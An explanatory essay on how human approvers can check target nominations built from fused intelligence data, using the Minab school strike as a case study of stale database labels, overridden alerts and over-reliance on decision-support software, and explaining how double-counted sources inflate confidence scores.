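# What Human Approvers Can Check in Target Nominations Built from Fused Data

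## What a target approver sees and what lies behind it

A target nomination is a formal proposal to attack a person, an object or a place. It goes, with a summary of the reasons, to an approver, a commander or official with authority to accept or reject it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, military lawyers and other reviewers examine parts of it first. Approvers have always worked from summaries because nobody has time to read every report behind every target. Those summaries now draw on data fusion, in which software combines drone and satellite imagery, intercepted signals, phone records, database entries and the outputs of statistical models into a single description or estimate. The approver sees the result on a screen, sometimes with a confidence figure.

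Outsiders can follow the American targeting process in some detail. The main public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out a cycle of six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results after a strike. NATO's *AJP-3.9* has a very similar cycle. Some American details may have changed since 2018, but outsiders can't check them against the copy of the joint doctrine that *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* refers readers to, because only holders of a military access card can open it.

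In this scheme, a target is an entity that performs a function for an adversary. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the official example, in which a terrorist network is the adversary and not a target, while a front company that ships lethal aid for the network would be a target. The case for an attack therefore rests on what the entity does, and a photograph of a building rarely establishes what people do inside it. The U.S. Air Force concedes that observers usually cannot see a target's function directly, and that conclusions about it can involve "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning".

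### From collection to approval

The chain starts with collection, such as a drone filming a street, a satellite photographing a compound, or an antenna recording a call. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2018 that demand for collection had generally outpaced supply, so some places and hours go unwatched. Analysts then turn the recordings into reports, which can reduce hours of film to two sentences and a long phone call to a translated extract.

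In the next stage, target development, analysts open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on one entity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) require it to include a name, a location, a code for the function, a description, the target's significance, nearby civilian concerns, and sources. A report that a building is "probably" a headquarters can end up as the code for a headquarters, which drops the uncertainty. A separate quality check follows, but it mainly establishes that the folder is complete and properly documented.

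Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate. The command that wants the target sends a request to the intelligence agencies, normally the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepted signals). They review nine elements, including location, function and sourcing. Each agency votes within its own field to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency abstains when it has no expertise on that kind of target, or no reporting of its own to check the intelligence against.

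An approver told only that vetting is complete cannot tell whether four agencies agreed, or one agreed and three had nothing to compare. The 2016 standards prevent one version of this problem by forbidding staff to record a missing vote as an abstention. Staff must instead tell the commander, or whoever validates the target on the commander's behalf, that the agency did not reply. Agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours when the command asks for expedited vetting. A vetting session should cover about 20 targets.

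Commanders may skip vetting, and a vote against a target does not bind them. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly advised against skipping it. Two years later their doctrine reserved vetting for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of possible dual use. They argued that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. That argument depends on the commander knowing which cases are risky, but a record with an error nobody suspects looks safe.

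In validation, a separate review from vetting, operations staff and lawyers ask whether striking the target, as the folder describes it, would fit the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's objectives. NATO assigns this review to a Target Validation Board, and its doctrine calls for legal advisers to request specific intelligence when they need it. American staff validate a target once for planning and again for engagement. A lawyer who reads "command post" in the folder can correctly conclude that a command post is a lawful target, even if the building is actually a clinic. Vetting is meant to find that error, and validation will find it only if somebody goes back to the evidence.

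The air, land and other component staffs choose which validated targets they want to strike in a given period and merge them into one prioritised list. (American staff use "nomination" both for the early proposal to develop a target and for this later proposal to strike it.) The target folders are far too long for planners to use, so targeting specialists condense each one into a brief. Planners build a plan from the briefs and present a summary of it to the joint force commander, who approves, rejects or changes the list. The folder is itself a condensation, and its contents are condensed at least twice more before they reach the commander. Cases with enough expected civilian harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President, who are even further from the raw material.

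### Planned targets and targets that arise during operations

The full sequence suits planned targets, which staff know about in advance. Some have a scheduled time of attack. Others are "on call," meaning the attack is planned but won't begin until someone locates the target. Targets of opportunity arise during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A few are complete surprises, while others were already on a list but had not been selected for that period. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating planned targets with fixed ones and targets of opportunity with moving ones, because the two categories differ in how much time the staff had.

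The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both cases but accept that staff may know less detail about a target of opportunity before a strike. The two routes can mix when the target is an individual. A man's role in an armed group may have been vetted for weeks, while the claim that he is in a certain house is twenty minutes old and unvetted. The summary on the screen puts both claims in one line.

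Positive identification, which comes before the attack, is reasonable certainty that the thing about to be hit is a legitimate military target. It rests on observation at the time, by eye, electronic signature or other technical means. It gives the operator a late chance to catch a mistake, but only one that the sensors can show. An operator can use a camera above a house to confirm that it is the house in the target folder, but not to confirm anyone's role in the chain of command.

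### What the software does

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of systems that use AI. They take in and organise many kinds of data, generate findings for particular users, let users build their own displays and reports, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share one body of knowledge among many people, and connect to older systems so that nobody has to retype data. In targeting, these functions apply to every step described above. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists uses that include identifying enemy forces and weapons, assessing their vulnerabilities and estimating the effects of particular munitions.

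The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in an army corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had required 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it. The comparison covers only staff numbers and does not show how often the smaller team was wrong or how much of the underlying material its members read.

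Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. That leaves open what the person knows when deciding. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that calling such software decision "support" assumes that it helps, when some uses appear to diminish the human role. Dorsey and Bo (2025) go further in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Outsiders can only partly verify those reports.

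Bad targeting decisions predate this software. NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

### An invented nomination

The nomination below is invented. It corresponds to no real person, system or strike.

| Field | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Person | "K.", militant commander |
| Location | House, marked on a map |
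| Confidence | 93% |
| Basis | Three sources |
| Civilians | No civilians observed |

The screen shows no dates. An American target folder under the 2016 standards would include the date of production and the date of the last update, so such information can exist in the folder without appearing on the screen. The approver also cannot tell how the software calculated the 93% or what it refers to. It could be the probability that K. is a commander, that K. is in the house, or that both are true.

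### Three gaps between the display and the evidence

The approver cannot see the sources. The phrase "three sources" refers to particular reports, each with a provenance, a record of where the information came from and what people or programs did to it. Sometimes the display leaves out this material for convenience, and a better display would show it. In other cases a report belongs to a compartment, a category of secret information open only to people specifically admitted to it, and the approver has not been admitted. Either way, the material exists, and someone could in principle look at it on the approver's behalf.

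Even with access to all the underlying data, an approver could not repeat some of the inferences. A person can redo the work of an older, rule-based program. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's range, which is calculated from fuel and speed with a simple formula, and the same input always produces the same output. With models that learn from data, the path from input to output is often hard to follow, so an approver who had every image and intercept might still be unable to work out why the figure came to 93 and not 70. Human judgement can be opaque too. An analyst who recognises a man by his walk after ten hours of video may struggle to explain how, but the approver can question the analyst and ask a colleague to watch the same video without being told the answer.

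The folder also contains no trace of people the system never detected. The detection software may fail to mark a child who crosses the courtyard in full view of a camera, which is a miss, or a family may be asleep under a roof that no sensor can see through, which is a coverage gap. In both cases the statement "No civilians observed" would be true, and an approver could read the whole folder and understand every inference without learning about the child or the family.

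### What a real check has to answer

The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. NATO takes "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, using all the information reasonably available at the time. For a nomination like K.'s, that means answering five questions.

- Is the identification right? Two claims need checking: that K. is a militant commander, and that the person in the house is K. If a phone connects them, everything hangs on device attribution, the inference that a particular person is carrying a particular phone or SIM card.
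- Is it current? According to reports that Just Security gathered, outdated target coding lay behind the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. US commands set a cut-off date for the intelligence behind each listed target, and a target past that date should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. The date an approver needs is that of the observation. A folder that someone updated yesterday can rest on a photograph from years ago, and a sighting of a man in a house may go stale within the hour.
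- Are the sources independent? An analyst's report, a database entry and a model's output look like three sources. If all of them go back to one intercepted call, an error in that call is an error in all three.
- Who else is there? The useful answer states which sensors watched the house, for how long, and whether they could have seen a person indoors. Without that, the approver cannot distinguish an empty house from one that nobody was able to look into.
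- What have others withheld? An agency may hold a report that contradicts the nomination and keep it in a compartment. The approver may have no right to read it, but can ask whether someone who has read everything still supports the strike, and can treat the lack of an answer as a reason to wait.

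## The Minab school strike, check by check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during morning lessons. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. US forces were attacking the base that morning, and their records still listed the school building as a military site. The most important question for an approver here was whether the information was still current.

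The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the details come from officials who spoke anonymously. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on officials who worked on the Pentagon inquiry, who said there were limits on what they could share, and on more than two dozen other people who described targeting procedures or gave background. The target folder and the approver's screen remain secret, so any account of what the approver could see is partly inference. The approver's identity is also unclear. A former official quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said that a three-star commander usually approves targets, and that sensitive ones can go higher.

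### What anyone could see from outside

The site changed its use slowly and in plain view of satellites.

| Date | What images of the site show |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the naval base share one compound |
| 2015–2016 | A wall cuts the building off from the base, and it gains its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground |
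| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children playing in the schoolyard |

Most of these dates come from images that journalists and outside experts examined after the strike. The last comes from *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the Turkish outlet Harici's summary of a CNN report. The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers near the building had been taken down and three public entrances opened.

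A reviewer could also have found the school online, without satellite imagery. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026) describes dozens of photographs of the children and their activities that the school had posted over several years. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

The approver probably saw the building listed under a category, though accounts differ on which one. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Officials in the Pentagon inquiry said the building's classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility had not been corrected. Any of these would have looked like a plausible military target to an approver or a lawyer who read only the folder.

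Targeting officials were reportedly using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the entrances had been there for at least three years. The officials might therefore have found the error without a new photograph, by comparing the image they had with an older one or by asking why a wall separated a Revolutionary Guard building from its own base.

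In American practice, human reviewers normally look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare images of the site pixel by pixel. Albergotti could not establish whether anybody asked for this at Minab. Reviewers would have needed a reason to ask, and nothing in the record indicated that the site had changed.

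### The remark of 2019

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reported that in 2019 a US intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst recognised the building as a likely school and told one other person.

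The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. It holds information on foreign installations and forces, and it serves as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the campaign. After the strike, it was still unclear which of the two it was.

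The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which automates more of the work. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised MIDB in 2020 for "long-standing deficiencies". Six years later, both systems are in use and the move to MARS is years behind schedule. An April 2026 revision of the military's non-public targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

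MARS, the newer database, would not necessarily have saved the school. At least two of the tools analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the authoritative database, and people familiar with the tools said the problem continues. MARS would have had the same gap unless somebody connected those tools to it or copied the remark into it.

Staff have struggled to keep MIDB current before. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. An effort that began in 2017 to refresh several thousand targets in North Korea took more than a year. The Defense Intelligence Agency had never treated Iran's navy as a leading concern and gave more attention to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. When analysts rushed to update Iranian records before the war, they started with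 mobile and more threatening targets. They left fixed sites for later, probably because buildings stay in place, even though their occupants can move out.

To the approver, an entry without the remark looked the same as an entry that nobody had ever questioned. An approver who didn't know about the remark could hardly have asked for it specifically, but could still have asked when someone last examined the building and where they recorded the result.

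### Warnings that the records were old

Another check reportedly alerted senior officers to the problem. In July 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old information, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly (summarised for the Anadolu news agency in Aydogan, 2026). Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Harici adds that both MIDB and MARS showed the need for an update, and that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason for going ahead and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

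If this account is right, the approver, or someone close to the approver, knew that the intelligence was too old to rely on without a fresh check. That is much more serious than missing a remark in an unconnected tool. Many news outlets carried the story, including Aydogan, Harici and Straight Arrow News, but they all rely on the same CNN report and its three unnamed sources, so they are not independent confirmations. The White House and Central Command neither confirmed nor denied the account, and pointed to the continuing investigation.

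It is also unclear which entry carried the warning. Both summaries describe the old record as that of the Revolutionary Guard facility beside the school, and the school building may not have had its own entry. The alert apparently concerned the age of the information, so a commander would not have learned from it that children now used the building. Because so many records on the list were old, similar alerts probably appeared on many targets that really were military sites, and an alert about age would not have made the school stand out.

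That may explain why commanders overrode the alerts, but overriding them was not a check. American commands set cut-off dates for intelligence so that approvers don't have to guess which old records are still accurate.

### Did anyone vet the target?

Vetting was the obvious step for resolving a warning about old data. The April 2026 doctrine calls it an "optional process" that a commander may start once the target list exists. Vetting would include any new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable."

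Bloomberg also reported that Central Command vetted targets before the attack on Iran. But three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Both statements can be true, because a command can vet only some targets, or vet a target once and never recheck it. The alerts that CNN described suggest that some records still needed vetting when commanders approved them. These reports don't establish whether the agencies voted on the Minab site, or when.

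A vote might not have caught the error either. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the investigators examined that agency's work too. An agency that compared the label with a seven-year-old picture and had no reason to study the wall could have concurred in good faith. Israel apparently did not check the target either. Two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had discussed it with the Israeli military beforehand.

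The school was a fixed building, and the United States had prepared plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The New York Times noted that information sometimes goes unverified in a fast-moving situation such as the opening days of a war. According to the officials in the inquiry, the hurry here came from the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the number of targets to attack on the first day was still a choice, and the strike on a fixed building could have waited for a new photograph.

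### What staff expected of Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System sat between the intelligence databases and the later human reviews. It combines more than 150 inputs. The American version also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents and help intelligence officers find points of interest.

The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which included judging how well each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Its output included precise coordinates and a ranking by importance. A high rank for the Minab site would have reflected how much planners wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and a ten-year-old record would not have lowered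 it.

The officials said some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target. It is not clear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

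A mistaken belief of this kind removes a check without anyone deciding to. An analyst who thinks the software looks for old data will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data is current, and so will the officer who receives the analyst's list. The approver sees no warning either, and cannot tell whether the software checked for old data.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of alerts that commanders ignored. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the databases and the target-development platform, while people who worked mainly in Maven saw a list without them. Or senior officers may have known about the alerts while their staff did not. The public accounts do not describe the screens in enough detail to show which explanation is right. In the first case, better software could have shown the approver the alerts, but in the second, the approver already knew about them.

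### The team that did not review the site

Central Command also had specialists in civilian harm, whose work includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings, judging who might be present and suggesting ways to strike with less risk to civilians. The Pentagon expanded such teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. The command afterwards refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

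No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The team's review was never mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. Someone in authority decided to leave the team out, so part of the chain of command must have known that this check was missing, but the approver of the Minab target may not have known.

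The officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised questions about the site, but it plausibly would have. Intelligence staff started from a record that described a military facility, and they had little reason to doubt it. A civilian-harm specialist would have examined the neighbourhood first and could have found the school, which had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation. Still, one person facing more than a thousand targets might easily have missed it.

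### The dispute over the cause

Former military officials told Albergotti in March 2026 that people, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had compiled the target list over decades, failed to recognise the changes in satellite images, and missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. They also said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a known building. Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a closer machine comparison of the images, or a simple internet search, could have exposed it. Officials who spoke to the New York Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

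The history of such errors supports them. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners ordered the strike, assuming that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. The failure closely resembled the one at Minab, though it involved neither a language model nor Maven.

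The officials from the Pentagon inquiry later told Bloomberg that the causes included over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence, compressed planning and the staff cuts. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The former officials explained where the false label came from, and the evidence for that is strong. Dated satellite images show when the site changed, and anyone can check them without trusting an official. The investigators also explained why the label had not been corrected by the day of the strike. Excessive trust in Maven could be part of the reason, even if the software worked as Palantir intended. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished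 report, although they took part in the inquiry. Many of Albergotti's sources described how the military usually selects targets.

Albergotti's claim that AI would have caught the error is plausible but untested. Software can compare images only if somebody supplies current ones and asks for the comparison.

Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander would ultimately answer for such a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer", according to Military Times. Military law also places responsibility on the commander.

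### What changed afterwards

After the strike Palantir added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again. They look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the person gave no figures for how many real errors the functions missed or how many of their warnings were false. It is also unclear which data they can search. A program that rereads the MIDB entry may notice that it is old, and to discover the school it would need recent imagery, public web pages or the tool that held the 2019 remark. The Pentagon announced a separate AI effort in June that includes checks of this sort against public sources such as online maps. (Methods for using one machine to check another raise questions of their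 own, which a later section takes up.)

People can also learn from a strike by examining it afterwards, but the record in this case is poor. The military normally assesses the result of an attack in three stages. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July CNN report by Cohen, found that staff finished the first two within a week and that the results pointed to American responsibility. Nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted the information from the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed part of this, telling CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace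 the third stage and that the two could not run together because the case needed people from outside the agencies involved.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached a harsher judgement. It concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was before attacking it, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would require to convict. The US Department of Defense declined to comment on the finding.

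The Pentagon's report has been nearly complete for months. An Air Force general from outside Central Command submitted it in April 2026, and the command has held it since. A US official told CNN that it was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November midterms at the earliest. By early December there was still no sign of a release. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, published about ten months into the war, describes investigations into civilian deaths in Iran as deliberately delayed. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would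 not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing, as it still did in October.

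## How combining sources hides where a claim came from

At Minab the stale label was in a single database entry, and a reviewer who opened the entry could have seen how old it was. A fused claim is harder to check because software merges the supporting reports before anyone reads the result. For K., the man in the invented nomination, the approver needs to know how many separate observations the "three sources" and the 93% are based on.

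### From separate reports to one description

Fusion starts with matching, in which the software decides which reports concern the same object. Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for a software library that tracks moving objects, includes code that does this in a simple simulation. Two sensors watch three objects, and each also produces about five false detections at every time step. The program measures how far each detection is from each object it is already tracking, relative to the uncertainty in position, so a 20-metre gap matters less when a position is uncertain. It rules out pairings beyond a set limit, keeps the set of pairings that fits best overall, and drops the rest. If it pairs a detection with the wrong object, one vehicle's movements enter another vehicle's history, and the final track doesn't show whether another pairing fitted almost as well. With people, matching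 means deciding whether a name in a report, a voice on a call and a face in a video belong to the same person.

The software then combines the matched estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose two independent sensors can each locate a car on a road to within about 10 metres. One puts it at the 91-metre mark and the other at 111. The combined estimate is 101 metres, with a typical error of about 7 metres. If the sensors had put the car at 100 and 102, both the estimate and its error would have been the same, because the standard formula calculates the error from the sensors' precision and doesn't take into account how far apart their readings are.

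Identity and intent come last, and no sensor measures either. A model infers them from things that correlate with being a fighter or a commander. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes Lavender, a database of people that the Israeli military has used to recommend targets. Lavender reportedly combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by score. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

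Those inputs can overlap even when nobody has copied anything. For example, a man displaced by fighting changes address several times, and his pattern of calls changes too. If a model treats the moves and the calls as separate evidence, it counts his displacement twice. It's unclear from public accounts whether Lavender corrects for this.

Many systems also base one inference on another. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it, takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Some of its models label objects in the images, while others extract names, places and intentions from text. According to Palantir, users can set rules that trigger an automatic notification. Such a rule may be easy to read, but its inputs can be inferences from other models. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body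 on AI, argues that AI adds uncertainty about where targeting data came from. She is especially worried about models trained on other models' output, because people then lose track of what the earlier system passed to the later one.

### How three reports become 93%

Suppose the 93% on the approver's screen is the probability that K. is a militant commander, and that the software started from a probability of 10%, perhaps because one in ten men with similar records had turned out to be commanders. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9.

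Bayes' rule is the standard way to update such a figure. It multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a certain kind of report exists for half of all commanders and a tenth of other men, the ratio is five. Suppose each of the three reports on K. has that ratio.

| Independent reports counted | Odds that K. is a commander | Probability |
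|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Two | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| Three | 125 to 9 | 93% |

The repeated multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make mistakes in the others more likely. Suppose all three come from one intercepted call, which an analyst reported, a clerk copied into a database and a model read there. Once the analyst had written the report, the other two would have followed whether or not K. was a commander, so each has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves the probability unchanged. K. is probably not a commander, because the correct probability is 36%, but the screen would still show three sources and 93%.

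Some cases fall in between. If the database entry had its own evidence and only the model repeated an earlier report, the answer would be 74%. An analyst who listened to the call again and corrected the translation would also have added some information, though less than a new source would.

Double counting also makes the software slow to correct itself. Suppose a new, independent report is five times more likely if K. is *not* a commander. If the software counted the original call only once, the report lowers the probability from 36% back to 10%. If it counted the call three times, the probability drops only from 93% to 74%, and K. still looks like a probable commander.

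The result also depends on the starting probability, which the approver can't see. If only one man in a hundred with a record like K.'s is a commander, three independent reports raise the probability that K. is one to 56%, while one report repeated three times raises it to 5%.

### Why nobody can work backwards from the score

Many different sets of evidence can produce a score of 93%. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of five, raise a starting probability of 10% to 93%. So do four such reports in favour and one equally strong report against. A single report with a ratio of 14 gives the same score from a starting probability of 50%. An approver would want to treat these cases differently, especially the one with a contrary report, but can't tell them apart from the score alone.

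Knowing the formula used to combine sources doesn't help without the inputs. In tracking, an engineer may know that two estimates once shared some data and still be unable to remove the shared part later. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) show in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that each time the software projects a moving object's position forward, it adds an allowance for unpredictable movement. The shared data blends with that allowance, and after a few steps no separate term for it remains to subtract. Someone therefore has to record the inputs before the software merges them (the next section covers how).

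### What independent sources are worth

The calculation for K. is also the best argument for fusion. Each report alone would leave his role in doubt, with a probability of 36%. If the three reports are independent, 93% is the right answer, and an approver who insisted on one conclusive source would discard good evidence.

The same holds for measurements. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example in which two estimates each have a variance (the square of the typical error) of 1. If their errors are independent, combining the estimates halves the variance to 0.5, because the errors often partly cancel. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that adding a poor sensor brings a more modest gain, but that it may observe something the better sensor cannot, or expose a fault in the better sensor. For example, a blurry thermal camera might show that a "tank"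 in a sharp daylight photograph has a cold engine and no crew, and so may be a decoy.

Militaries can hardly avoid fusing data. Wood and colleagues consider machine processing increasingly unavoidable given how much data militaries now collect, and human analysts have to combine sources too. At Minab, satellite images and the school's own website both contradicted the database label, so combining more sources would have helped if somebody had acted on the contradiction. These benefits all depend on the sources being independent, which approvers can seldom confirm.

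### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers who build sensor networks call this problem "data incest". *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network* (McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa, 2003) defines it as the repeated use of identical information as if it were independent. It can happen when data from one sensor reaches the same destination by two routes, even if no sensor is faulty and no operator is careless.

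The Stone Soup tutorial simulates a network in which Sensor 1's data reaches the main fusion centre twice. Sensor 1 sends its data there directly and also to a second centre, which combines it with data from Sensor 2 and forwards the result to the main centre. The tutorial then repeats the simulation without the link from Sensor 1 to the second centre. Both networks receive the same measurements, but the computed uncertainty is lower in the one with the extra link. The tutorial points out that a naive observer might take this for better performance.

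Counting the same views more than once can hurt the best-informed person most. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) simulates a company in which workers and middle managers pass their views up to one senior manager along several paths. When the simulation merged the views without removing repeats, the senior manager's estimate had a mean squared error of about 0.31. An algorithm that removed the repeats cut this to 0.14. The errors of two people lower in the hierarchy fell much less, from 0.37 to 0.28 and from 0.35 to 0.27. A commander at the top of a reporting chain is in a similar position to the senior manager, although a simulated company is only loosely comparable to a military staff.

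Forsling and colleagues simulate a car and a truck that both track a van as it approaches a junction and keep exchanging their estimates. At first, naive fusion works fairly well. But as the repeated exchanges inflate the car's confidence, its software gives less weight to new measurements, and when the van turns, the estimated track carries on past the turn. This is one simulated run, though they describe the result as typical. In the K. example, the contrary report likewise gets too little weight when it arrives.

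Keeping the two trackers apart would not have prevented all shared errors. Forsling and colleagues list three ways estimates come to share errors. Two systems may use the same data, their sensors may interfere with each other, or both may follow an object whose unpredictable movements throw them off at the same moment, even if the systems have never exchanged a message. A reviewer who finds no copied report in a target nomination has therefore ruled out only the use of the same data. Two analysts can still misread separate videos in the same way because they share a mistaken idea of how commanders behave.

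*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) describes an algorithm that can remove repeated information exactly. The algorithm needs a complete record of who passed what to whom, and even with that record, exact removal is impossible for some patterns of sharing. An intelligence staff that draws on several agencies, foreign partners and decades-old databases is unlikely to have such a record.

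### A cautious method and what it costs

Covariance intersection is a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how much they overlap. For a single quantity, such as a position along a road, call the two estimates x₁ and x₂ and their variances P₁ and P₂. The ordinary formula for independent estimates adds up their precision:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precision instead:

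1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that makes P as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to one, information that both estimates contain is counted only once. Forsling and colleagues prove that if neither input understates its own uncertainty, the stated uncertainty of the result is never smaller than the real one, however the two estimates are related. If both sensors report low uncertainty while tracking the wrong car, the method will not reveal the error.

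This caution reduces precision. In Graf's example, with two estimates of variance 1, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1, so the second estimate adds nothing. That is correct if one estimate is a copy of the other, but if they are independent, the method loses half the available precision. With variances of 1 and 4, it keeps the better estimate and discards the other.

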